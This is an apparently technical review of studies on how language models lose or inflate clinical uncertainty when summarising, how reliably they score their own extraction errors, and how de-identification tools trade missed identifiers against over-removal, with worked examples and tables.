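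The scoring is hard to check. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, reviewed 891 of the extracted pairs and found 82% correct. The full cue list has "possible" and "could be" under two different levels, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers assigned levels to the rewritten text. If they searched it for the same cues, "we saw no sign of pneumonia" would pass, but "your scan didn't show pneumonia" might look like a definite diagnosis. The reported outcomes also don't account for 7% to 16% of the surviving pairs.

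This also affects the gain from the guarded prompt. That prompt instructed the models to stay as close as possible to the original meaning and level of detail, which probably made them reuse more of the original wording. Rules that match familiar wording would then find more matches, even where a freer version had expressed the same doubt. The researchers also favoured documents with a wide range of uncertainty, averaging 3.5 of the five levels each, so ordinary notes may contain fewer hedges. The study is good evidence that loss is common in such documents, but a hospital can't use it to predict what share of its own hedges will disappear.

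### When asking for accuracy makes a summary worse

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that asking a model to be accurate can make it more likely to overgeneralise. They checked 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models, for conclusions that had become too broad. A summary counted as too broad if it turned a result about a specific group into a general statement, moved a past result into the present tense or turned a description into advice, and the original had not done the same.

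The accuracy prompt told the models to "stay faithful to the source material" and "not introduce any inaccuracies", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025). It almost doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

The effect varied a lot between models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's summaries contained one in 46 cases with the plain prompt and 87 with the accuracy prompt, and ChatGPT-4o's went from 65 to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. All of these models are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an "ironic rebound", like the effect of telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this, and it wouldn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

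These results don't contradict the gains from prompts about hedging, because the studies measured different things. If the letter says "the patient tolerated penicillin in March" and the summary says "the patient tolerates penicillin", Peters and Chin-Yee would count the summary's claim as broader because it turns one past event into a standing fact, even though the letter had no hedge to lose. Shortening "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" does lose a hedge, but it needn't change the tense, the group or the advice. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that many of the overbroad summaries still contained words such as "may" and "suggests". A prompt could therefore preserve every hedge and still produce broader claims.

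The wording of the request also matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. Belem and colleagues first asked the models to preserve the meaning, then added instructions not to hallucinate and, finally, to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, average distortion across the five models fell from 64.3% to 41.9% on news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% on paraphrasing.

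The more general instructions, without mentioning certainty, brought distortion on news down to 47.3%, which was about three quarters of the total improvement. So a general request for fidelity doesn't always backfire, and the choice of models and measure probably explains part of the difference from the 2025 study. But on the paraphrasing task, the general instructions only reduced inflation from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding the line about certainty reduced it to 19.4%, roughly the same as the rate of deflation.

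It therefore makes sense to name what the summariser has to keep, including hedges, numbers, tense and the group a result applies to, instead of just asking for accuracy. This is a reasonable but untested guess, because neither team tried the other's prompt or measure. Even the best prompt in Belem and colleagues' tests altered the certainty of about four sentences in ten. It evened out the errors between too strong and too weak, but that doesn't help a patient whose summary leaves out the word "possible".

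### Why models strengthen claims

Compression is probably not the main reason that summaries inflate certainty, although hedges are easy words to cut. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, but even in rewrites within one word of the original length, several models strengthened 45% to 55% of the findings on the news task. Du and colleagues found that all three models kept the level of certainty more often in handover summaries than in patient versions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if compression were the main cause. Human experts can also shorten text without this problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found that expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly more likely to generalise than the original articles, while summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost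 five times the odds of generalising that the expert summaries had.

Genre explains some of the rest. Asked for a news sentence, the models tended to write that scientists "have discovered" something, and this task was still more prone to inflation after the researchers controlled for length. Real news reports of the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9%, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists weren't working to the same instructions, but it suggests that imitating the average news story doesn't fully explain the models' distortions. Genre also can't explain the plain paraphrases, where the models had no style to imitate but still changed 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings.

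The evidence on plain language is mixed. Patient versions did worse than handover summaries in Du and colleagues' tests, but in the other study, four of the five models distorted fewer X-ray sentences when simplifying than when paraphrasing. That study's simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and its paraphrasing prompt did not, so the instructions may matter more than the style.

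The effect of preference training is harder to judge. Developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and if people prefer confident answers, the models may learn to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a bias towards confident wording appeared after this kind of training, but that work was on answering questions, not rewriting text. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, generalised less than ChatGPT-4o. This is weak evidence that preference training is responsible, because we can't tell from the preview label how much of it the model had received. Neither team ran a proper test, which would give one model the same rewriting task before and after such training.

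Two other explanations look less likely. Belem and colleagues found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between the models' stated views on each scientific finding and the direction of distortion, so the models probably aren't just strengthening claims they agree with. Distortion also rose when the models were set to always pick the most likely next word, so random word choice isn't the main cause. The two studies disagree on this point, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that the same kind of setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. They used older models and a different measure, so a developer should test the setting on the actual task before relying on it.

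### Checking claim by claim

Many changes remain despite prompting, so the summary needs a separate check against the source. For example, a doctor's letter might say, "Possible pneumonia on chest X-ray. No effusion. Repeat film to rule out a mass."

The first step is to list the hedged claims before writing the summary, because a checker that starts from the finished summary can easily miss a doubt that was dropped. Each entry should copy the exact words from the letter, including the words that signal doubt and what they apply to, so that ordinary code can verify the quotation. Denials and planned tests are also worth listing, because a careless rewrite can reverse them. In Du and colleagues' scheme, "ruled out" marks a condition as certainly absent, while "rule out" marks it as unsettled.

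A model may leave some hedges off the list, and those hedges then go unchecked. GPT-4 missed 13 of the 107 expressions in the final list from Kolagar and Zarcone's linguists. A separate search for known cues can catch some of what the model misses, including the bare question marks that doctors use for an open question. The search will miss unusual wording, which the model may catch.

The summariser then writes its draft from a prompt that includes the list and an instruction to keep each entry's level of certainty. A second model call then checks whether the draft states each entry with more, less or the same certainty, or leaves it out. As in Belem and colleagues' method, the checker should receive the two statements in both orders, with neither labelled as the original.

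| Letter | First draft | Result | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" | Stronger | "Possible pneumonia" |
| "No effusion" | "No effusion" | Same | "No effusion" |
| "Repeat film to rule out a mass" | "Mass ruled out" | Stronger, and now a denial | "Repeat film to rule out a mass" |

The safest repair is to paste the doctor's own words back into the record. If the model rewrote the whole summary, it could strengthen other claims, including ones that had passed the check. Copying also limits the harm from false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags about one in eight faithful statements, as the judge did in its early trial, the record only gains a little more of the letter's original wording. After the repair, the program should run the comparison again, in case the pasted words contradict a sentence next to them.

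A missing claim needs different handling, because summarising involves leaving things out. The program can judge the omission, like any other gap, by the harm it could do to the reader. A receptionist booking a room may not need to know about the effusion, but a summary for the patient's doctor should include the pneumonia and the unfinished search for a mass.

Belem and colleagues suggest using a comparison of this kind to reject unfaithful rewrites, but they did not test how well it works. There is some support for its separate parts, since models are better at spotting a changed hedge when asked to than at keeping it while they write. A hospital could try the procedure on a few hundred of its own letters and have clinicians count the hedges that still go missing. The comparison also assumes that the listed words are correct. If the summariser misread a smudged "probable" as "possible"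 at the start, both texts will agree and the check will pass, so the reliability of the reading needs a separate estimate.

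## Estimating where the extraction is wrong

A language model's own signals give some indication of where its extraction is wrong, but they aren't reliable enough for a practice to leave unflagged fields unchecked. In Kumar's tests of GPT-4o on invoices, these signals scored a correct field higher than an incorrect one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trained classifier that also used evidence from the page and a second reading did so 93% of the time.

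A model's own confidence doesn't reflect errors made before the text reached it. Suppose scanning software reads the smudged dose as "50 mg" and passes that text to the summariser. The model copies "50 mg" with near certainty because copying is easy. That confidence is justified for the copying, but it doesn't measure whether the software read the smudge correctly. Kumar gives this as the main reason that a model's confidence fails on real documents.

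### What the model reports about itself

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The logarithm of the chosen token's probability is its log-probability. To score a whole field, developers usually average these and convert the result back into a probability. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, did this for fields of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

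confidence = exp((log p₁ + … + log pₘ) ÷ m)

Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a prescription takes up ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.999 and the "50" in the dose a probability of 0.5. The field still scores 0.93 if the score is the geometric mean.

Using the lowest probability instead would give 0.5. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) tested that rule on legal documents and found it insufficient on its own, because LLaMA was sometimes very confident in a wrong answer. Both rules also penalise harmless uncertainty, for example between "3 times" and "three times". Many developers can't use either rule, because both need log-probabilities. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's models did not expose them when Goh and Mueller (2026) ran their tests for *Real-Time Trustworthiness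 Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*.

The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This can be done with any model, but the older results are poor. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stated an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Those models were answering exam-style questions rather than extracting fields, but Kumar's result for GPT-4o on invoices was also weak.

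A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much better in Vera Zúñiga's tests on emergency notes. Its stated confidence had a calibration error (ECE) of only 0.014 before any adjustment. This is less impressive than it looks, because Haiku made few errors on these notes, which another Claude model had written. A model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by reporting high confidence on almost every answer.

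In a harder test in the same study, code prompted a simulated clinician to confirm any value that could change the patient's risk category and had a rescaled confidence below a threshold.

| Confirm below | Confirmations in 1,200 cases | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 989 | 19 |

The first nine errors took two confirmations each to find. The next ten took 971 in total, because Haiku had given those errors the same near-certain scores as hundreds of correct values. Stated confidence therefore seems useful for picking out the most doubtful fields first, but a field with a high score may still be wrong. The documentation for *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates medical literature reviews, similarly describes the model's confidence scores as uncalibrated and limits their use to deciding what a person should look at first.

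### Asking more than once

Another approach is to run the same extraction several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. If four runs out of five give "50 mg", the field scores 0.8. Five runs allow only six possible scores, so many fields tie. The larger problem is that this method reveals only errors where the answers differ between runs. If the scanning software has already turned the smudge into "50 mg", all five runs will return that dose.

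*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that rates a value as high confidence if every run gives the same number and no inference was needed. It also gives a high rating when every run finds no reported value. That is reasonable if the model had the whole document, but if an allergy is listed only on a second page that the model never received, five runs will agree that none is reported.

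Exact matching doesn't work for sentences, since "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia is suspected" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p(c) × ln p(c)

If pneumonia is "possible", however it is worded, in three of five summaries and definite in the other two, the entropy is 0.67. It is 0 if all five summaries mean the same thing and 1.61 if they all differ in meaning. For a long summary, it makes sense to calculate the entropy of each claim separately, because one inconsistent diagnosis would barely affect a comparison of whole summaries.

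Semantic entropy depends on how the program groups meanings. If it treats "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" as equivalent, it would calculate an entropy of 0 when samples are split between the two, and miss that some dropped "possible". Like plain agreement, semantic entropy also misses any error that every sample repeats. Kumar left it out of his comparison because a short field has to match the right value almost exactly, so an answer with the same meaning can still be wrong.

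The evidence suggests that different models often fail on the same fields, so a second model may repeat the first one's error. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 fields from eight papers on knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21, not counting partly correct answers. Both were wrong on 15 of the same fields, when about one would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

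When GPT-5.2 was wrong, Gemini gave a fully correct answer only 9 times in 25. Comparing the two models' answers would still have caught the shared failures where the wrong answers differed, but the published table doesn't show how many did. The table also doesn't match the paper's headline claim that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields. In the table, those fields add up to 339, or 88.3%.

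Disagreement can also mean the reference answer is wrong. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), nearly all the models disagreed with the expert-made dataset on certain values, and the dataset turned out to be wrong about them.

### Checking a field against the source

An answer that stays the same when the extraction is repeated may still have no support in the source. The simplest way to check for support doesn't require a second model. Vera Zúñiga had the extractor copy the shortest passage that supported each value. Ordinary code then searched the note for that exact passage and changed the value to "unknown" if the passage wasn't there.

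This stops a model from inventing evidence, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real quotation. For example, it might quote "Mother allergic to penicillin" as evidence that the patient is allergic. The search also doesn't help if the text already contains a misread dose, or if the model overlooked a value.

The evidence has to be words that code can find in the source. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested a weaker check by asking a model to review a table of extracted data containing planted errors. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, citing page numbers as evidence that those cells were right. The model dates from 2025 or earlier, so a current one may well do better, but a page number alone is weak evidence from any model.

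A model can also judge whether the source supports each field. Goh and Mueller found that judging each field in a separate call worked better than scoring all the fields in one call, but a record with more than 50 fields then needs more than 50 calls. Asking for one overall verdict took little compute, but the judge tended to miss mistakes in some fields. Their method, CONSTRUCT, makes five calls at once with different instructions. Some calls score the whole record, some score each field, and some list suspect fields before giving an overall score. Each field's final score is a plain average.

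With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, CONSTRUCT ranked errors better than both simpler kinds of judging for outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A hospital may therefore be able to check a large model's output with a smaller, cheaper model. But Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed the method, and they prepared the test data. CONSTRUCT's scores are meant for ranking errors, not as calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.98 doesn't imply a 2% chance of a mistake. A practice could use the scores to decide which fields to check first, but not to apply a flagging threshold of 0.3% for doses.

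### ExtractConf

Kumar's system, ExtractConf, combines most of these signals. GPT-4o reads each invoice twice, with different instructions. In one call, named Hunter, it gives the value of each field, and in the other, named Mapper, it scans the invoice and lists the values it finds.

The two readings tend to fail in different ways. Hunter has set fields to fill, so it is prone to supply a plausible value for one that isn't on the page. Mapper has no set fields and reports only what stands out, so it is more likely to miss small print. If Hunter returns a purchase order number and Mapper doesn't, the number may be invented. Running Hunter five times wouldn't reveal this, because each run has the same field to fill.

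ExtractConf then calculates 40 features for each field. They include the log-probabilities from both calls, whether the two values match, how far apart on the page the calls found them, and how sharp the image is there. Other features compare the value with the output of separate optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns images of text into characters and gives each word a confidence score. Kumar trained a classifier on 1,072 labelled fields to predict from these features whether a value was correct, and tested it on another 267 fields, where 26.6% of the extracted values were wrong.

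| Method | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier, log-probability features | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier, OCR features | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| Classifier, all features | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Classifier, all features, rescaled | 0.926 | 0.034 |

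The full classifier ranked fields far better than any of the three untrained methods, but before rescaling, its scores were less well calibrated than those from simple agreement. A practice that installed it without rescaling would check the right fields first but get misleading probabilities.

Training accounts for much of the improvement. Moving from the average log-probability to a classifier built on log-probability features raises the AUC from 0.705 to 0.880, almost four fifths of the total gain. The classifier also had the advantage of knowing each field's type and using log-probabilities from the Mapper call, but the token probabilities evidently contained a lot of information that a plain average discards. Kumar didn't apply the same training to five-sample agreement or stated confidence, so we don't know how much of the gap they could have closed.

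The differences between the trained versions are less certain. Only about 71 of the 267 test fields were wrong, so the 95% margins are roughly ±0.03 around 0.928 and ±0.04 around 0.880. Adding Mapper raised the AUC by 0.017, which is less than either margin. The comparisons use the same fields, so they are somewhat more reliable than the separate margins suggest, but a different set of invoices could easily change the order of the trained versions. It would be very unlikely to erase their lead over the untrained methods.

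Kumar concludes that extraction errors come from the document rather than the model, because OCR features outperformed log-probability features. That seems too strong, and not only because the difference was small. The two most important features in the full classifier measure how closely GPT-4o's value matches the words the OCR software found in that part of the page. A mismatch could mean that the page is hard to read, or that GPT-4o miscopied a clear number. Another explanation is that OCR software is a good check whatever the cause of the error, because it reads the page independently and is built differently from the model. This would also fit the weaker result from pairing GPT-5.2 with Gemini.

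Kumar works for Perfios, a software vendor, and used only English-language business documents. The design is worth trying on a newer model, but the figures don't predict how it would perform on hospital letters.

### How much to accept unchecked

A risk-coverage curve shows what a ranking is worth in practice. Sort the fields from the highest score to the lowest, accept the top k, and work out the share of accepted fields that are wrong. Here are ten invented fields, three of them wrong:

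| k | Score of the kth field | Correct? | Errors accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | No | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | Yes | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | Yes | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.71 | Yes | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.65 | No | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.52 | Yes | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.40 | No | 3 | 30% |

If the practice tolerates an error rate of 15%, it can accept seven fields and have someone check the other three. If it tolerates 10%, it can accept only three, because the field that scored 0.93 is wrong. A confident error stays among the accepted fields at every lower cut-off, so it counts towards the error rate each time.

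Averaging the last column gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is 0.15 here. Lower is better. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong fields at the bottom and score 0.06, and a random ranking would average 0.30.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Kumar's report that ExtractConf is 99.1% accurate when it accepts the top 80% of fields. Only about 196 of the 267 fields were correct, and 80% of 267 is 214, so even a perfect ranking would have accepted about 18 errors, for an accuracy of 92%. The paper's abstract gives the same 99.1% for "the top confidence band", which is possible if that band is much smaller than 80% of fields.

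His reported AURC of 0.043, 70% below the figure for average log-probability, has a similar problem. A score with an AUC of 0.928 puts 7.2% of right–wrong pairs in the wrong order, so the AURC can't fall below about 0.05 with this many errors in the data. The AUC doesn't depend on these figures, so it is the safer result to quote. A practice that wants to know how many fields it can leave unchecked should draw the curve from its own records.

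### Values for fields that are blank

Invented values were very common in small, older models. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) tested open models on licensing documents for dams. Models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters found at least 93% of the values in the documents, but between 57% and 85% of the values they returned were wrong. According to the study, this happened because the models filled in plausible values when the document had none.

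Some overfilling is harder to spot. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset about a metal-coating process, a model often filled optional fields that human labellers had left empty with a summary of other fields. The summary may be accurate, but a reader could mistake it for a separate observation. In a medical record, "allergies: patient treated for pneumonia" would at least look odd, but if a pneumonia patient's record also said "other conditions: chest infection", the patient would seem to have two illnesses.

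Newer models do better when the task is simple. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* tested four models on extracting one number from each radiology report, such as the largest diameter of a lung nodule. On the nodule task, Llama and o1-mini did significantly worse when the report gave no diameter. The newer GPT-5-mini got 99.0% to 99.7% right across the three tasks, so at most 1% of its answers on any task could have been invented numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 still made a related error in Vera Zúñiga's tests, recording a finding as absent when the note didn't mention it, about once in every 45 cases. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B tended to err the other way, marking 17% of documented negatives as unknown, which is safer because it leads to a question instead of a false denial.

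The output format can also make a model more likely to fill a field. Many services offer a mode that blocks any token that would break a required format, or schema. If the schema requires "dose" to be a number, the model can't write "unreadable" there. *ExtractBench*, published in February, tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Switching this mode on reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, largely because the services rejected complex schemas outright.

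*ExtractBench* also suggests that strict formats stop a model from skipping a difficult field or leaving it empty. The benchmark doesn't measure how many invented values this causes, but every field in the schema should allow an empty value, with a separate place for the reason, because these options are easy to add. The summariser should also have to quote its evidence, since the source contains no supporting text for a value invented to fill a blank.

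A claim that something is missing is harder to check, because no passage proves it. For the allergy field, code can search the letter for "allerg", "reaction" and common drug names, and a Mapper-style reading can look for anything relevant. If neither finds anything, and the program has confirmed that it read every page, "not mentioned" is a reasonable entry.

### Guesses at characters nobody can read

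Guessing at damaged words from context often helps. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained a model to use context when reading blurred signs and labels in video, and it beat much larger models on text no more than 20 pixels high. They also report that current models still struggle with blurred and low-resolution text. A guess from context is usually right on a shop sign and seldom does harm. It is riskier on a prescription, because context favours the usual dose and the doctor may have chosen an unusual one on purpose.

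Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested how far models rely on such guesses. They altered characters in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts so that the page no longer showed the expected word. All five open-weight vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than two traditional OCR systems did. Similar-looking errors could also depend on the image to very different degrees, so a wrong character in the output doesn't show whether the model misread the image or hardly used it.

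Good results on standard tests may not show that a model is reliable enough for a hospital. *When Low CER is Not Enough* points out that most such tests use clean scans of modern documents, where a model can score well partly by predicting ordinary language. When a dose is smudged, the number the model predicts may not be the one written on the page.

Traditional OCR software can also get the size of a number badly wrong. In the study of model consensus, two of the papers were available only as images, and OCR corrupted their exponents. A corrupted exponent changes a value by a factor of ten or more, such as from 5 mg to 50 mg. If every model receives the same corrupted text, their agreement doesn't show that the value is correct.

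It therefore seems best to extract a dose with two readers, one working from the image and one using traditional OCR, and compare the numbers. If they differ, or if the OCR software reports low confidence in that word, the summariser should record both readings and the location on the page. If both give 50 mg with high confidence, the value is more likely to be right, though the same stray mark can still cause both to misread it. If neither can read the number, the summariser should mark the gap with a visible symbol rather than the blank space that He and colleagues used.

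### Where newer models still go wrong

Newer models usually make fewer extraction errors, but the improvement depends heavily on the task. In Goh and Mueller's tests, GPT-4.1-mini got 86.3% of fields right when describing data tables, and GPT-5 got 95.6%. On insurance claims, the figures were 75.0% and 76.7%. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* also found that accuracy varied when five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, extracted facts about published psychology studies. The models were most accurate on information the papers stated outright, and less accurate when the answer required interpretation.

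Many records can contain errors even when accuracy per field is high. GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right when extracting personal data, but it got every field right in only 46% of documents. A hospital that upgrades its summariser would have fewer errors to find, but it still couldn't assume that a given letter was free of them. The old model's confidence scores may not be comparable with the new model's, because the two can assign probabilities differently.

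### Recalibration and changes in the documents

Recalibration uses observed accuracy to turn raw scores into probabilities. A developer takes labelled fields not used in training and measures the share correct at different scores. If 160 of 200 fields scoring between 0.9 and 1 are right, a new field in that range gets 0.8. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls, so a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities all more extreme or all less extreme. It needs fewer labels but can't fix a model that is overconfident on some scores and underconfident on others.

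On Vera Zúñiga's notes, temperature scaling reduced Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error only from 0.048 to 0.033, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.002. The labelled and test fields came from the same set of synthetic notes, which is the easiest case for recalibration.

The new probabilities describe the documents that supplied the labels, and may be wrong for other kinds. Suppose a hospital calibrates its scores on typed letters, where fields with a raw score of 0.95 are right 98% of the time. It then starts scanning handwritten letters, where fields with that score are right only 60% of the time. The summariser will still report 98% for those fields, because it still converts a raw score of 0.95 to 98%.

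Shrestha and Kim found that a model can be underconfident on one type of document and overconfident on another. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than its token probabilities implied on most sections of official US drug labels, but it was overconfident on chest X-ray reports, as was Llama 4 Maverick. A correction learned on the drug labels would have raised the X-ray scores, which were already too high.

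Differences in marking may explain part of that reversal. GPT-5-mini judged whether the text supported each drug-label item, whereas each X-ray item had to match a doctor's annotation exactly, in both wording and category. The stricter rule counts some reasonable extractions as errors, which makes a model look more overconfident.

Error rates also varied widely between sections of the drug labels, which all had the same marking. Only 2.3% of all items were wrong, so a single rule with a 5% error limit accepted everything. But in the section on use in children, about 26% were wrong, and no cut-off could bring the error rate among accepted items below 5%. Similarly, a hospital that pools all its fields could report excellent average accuracy even if the doses it extracts are unreliable.

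Shrestha and Kim used conformal prediction, which aims to guarantee an error rate without needing accurate probabilities. Using half of the X-ray data, they chose the lowest cut-off for each model at which no more than 10% of accepted items were wrong, then applied it to the other half. The cut-offs rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items and 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's. In the test half, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted items and 13.0% of Llama 4 Maverick's were wrong, so both models missed the 10% target.

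The paper's formula sets a cut-off that just meets the target on the labelled data, which leaves no margin for chance. A more cautious cut-off would probably have met the target, but it would have rejected more. The method also assumes that new documents resemble the labelled ones, so it would fail on handwriting in the same way that ordinary recalibration would.

Hedged findings were the worst category for both models. Of the findings each model labelled as uncertain, 30.5% of GPT-4.1's and 44.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's matched the doctors' annotations. No cut-off met the 10% limit, so the method sent all of them for review. This is one more reason to copy the doctor's wording, such as "possible pneumonia", instead of having the model choose a category.

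Kumar trained his classifier on invoices, then tested it on receipts. Its ranking was still fairly good, with an AUC of 0.858, but its calibration error was 0.237. Rescaling reduced that to 0.025. He describes this as working without retraining. The classifier wasn't retrained, but the rescaling used labelled receipts. He doesn't report what happens when the scaling fitted on invoices is applied to receipts, which is the situation a hospital would face on the day its documents changed.

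The labels can be unreliable. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two reviewers judged whether models had made errors when extracting study outcomes. They agreed on 76% of cells for ChatGPT-4o and 87% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models are old, but the difficulty comes from the reviewers and the material. Recalibration can't establish that a dose has a 0.3% chance of being wrong if reviewers disagree about one cell in eight, although doses are probably easier to judge than study outcomes.

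A hospital should calibrate its scores separately for typed letters, handwritten letters and scans, and separately for doses if it has enough of them. Someone should also check a small random sample of the fields the system accepts, because checking only flagged fields would miss errors the system was confident about. When a new form or scanner arrives, the hospital can no longer rely on the old probabilities, so someone should check every dose until the hospital has labelled enough new documents to estimate new ones.

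## Marking what sanitisation removed or may have missed

A sanitiser has to find the right words to remove, so it makes extraction errors. It can miss identifiers, such as a patient's surname, or wrongly remove other words, such as the name of a disease. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of privacy risks in medical text, gives recall and precision as the usual measures. Recall is the share of identifiers that the software removed, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers.

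Suppose a doctor writes, "Mr Reid has Parkinson's disease. His daughter Anna will collect him." A sanitiser that swaps names for invented ones might return, "Mr Cole has Henderson's disease. His daughter Anna will collect him." This leaves in a real name and removes a diagnosis, but the text reads smoothly. A downstream reader without the original can't tell that Anna is a real name, and could easily take Henderson's for a rare disease.

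### How de-identification works

De-identification means removing the details that identify a person. Usually, a model picks out stretches of text, or spans, that might identify someone, scores each one, and replaces those that score above a threshold.

If "Reid" scores 0.98, "Parkinson" 0.6 and "Anna" 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 produces both errors above. Lowering it to 0.3 removes all three words, and raising it to 0.7 removes only "Reid". No threshold removes both names and keeps the disease, because the model scores "Parkinson" higher than "Anna".

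Developers have mostly preferred to remove too much, since a missed name can breach a patient's privacy. Under the cost rule for flags, they assign a much larger loss to a miss than to an unnecessary removal. A large language model often returns the rewritten text without scores, so the developer has to adjust the balance between misses and unnecessary removals by changing the prompt.

### Recall and over-removal in tests

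Older tools missed many identifiers, masked too much harmless text, or did both. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) built *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* from 1,268 European Court of Human Rights cases, in which annotators marked the details that could reveal the applicant's identity. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, masked about 71% of the identifying text. But it masked every mention of only 46% of direct identifiers, such as full names and case numbers. It missed all the case numbers, which are public and point to a single applicant. A general-purpose name recogniser masked 91% of the identifying text, but more than half of what it masked could have stayed.

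Longformer, a language model that the researchers trained on the court cases, did better. When training penalised misses and unnecessary removals equally, it had a recall of 86.0% and a precision of 92.5%. When training penalised misses ten times as heavily, recall rose to 93.5% and precision fell to 79.5%.

Newer language models miss fewer identifiers, but many still remove too much. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 on referral letters and discharge summaries with invented identifiers added. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on real notes from a children's cancer service in Texas.

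| Model | Documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 referral letters | 99% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,000 discharge summaries | 94% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 cancer notes | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 cancer notes | 93.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 cancer notes | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 cancer notes | 96.9% | 61.3% |

The first team counted words and the second counted whole identifiers, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Llama 3.3 is now old, and both Claude models have successors that the study didn't cover.

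On the referral letters, Llama 3.3 removed all but 66 of 7,280 sensitive words, along with 2,404 ordinary ones. That is only 1.6% of the ordinary words, but a quarter of everything it removed. ClinicalBERT, a smaller medical model, removed 19% of the ordinary words. Part of that is probably because doctors' and clinics' names weren't labelled as sensitive.

Precision also treats all unnecessary removals alike. Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that losing a drug name is worse than losing "the". An existing automatic check compares the diagnosis codes that a model predicts from a note before and after cleaning, but they found that it overlooks other losses, such as a patient's employment or family circumstances. Pilán and colleagues instead weight each masked word by how hard it is to guess from the rest of the document:

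information lost = −log(probability of the word in its context)

With base-2 logarithms, a word that a language model would guess half the time counts as 1 bit, and a word it would guess once in a thousand counts as about 10 bits. This is an improvement, but it measures how surprising a word is rather than how much harm removing it would do. A model might easily guess the usual dose of a drug, but the patient would still need the letter to state it.

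### Identifiers that only the hospital would recognise

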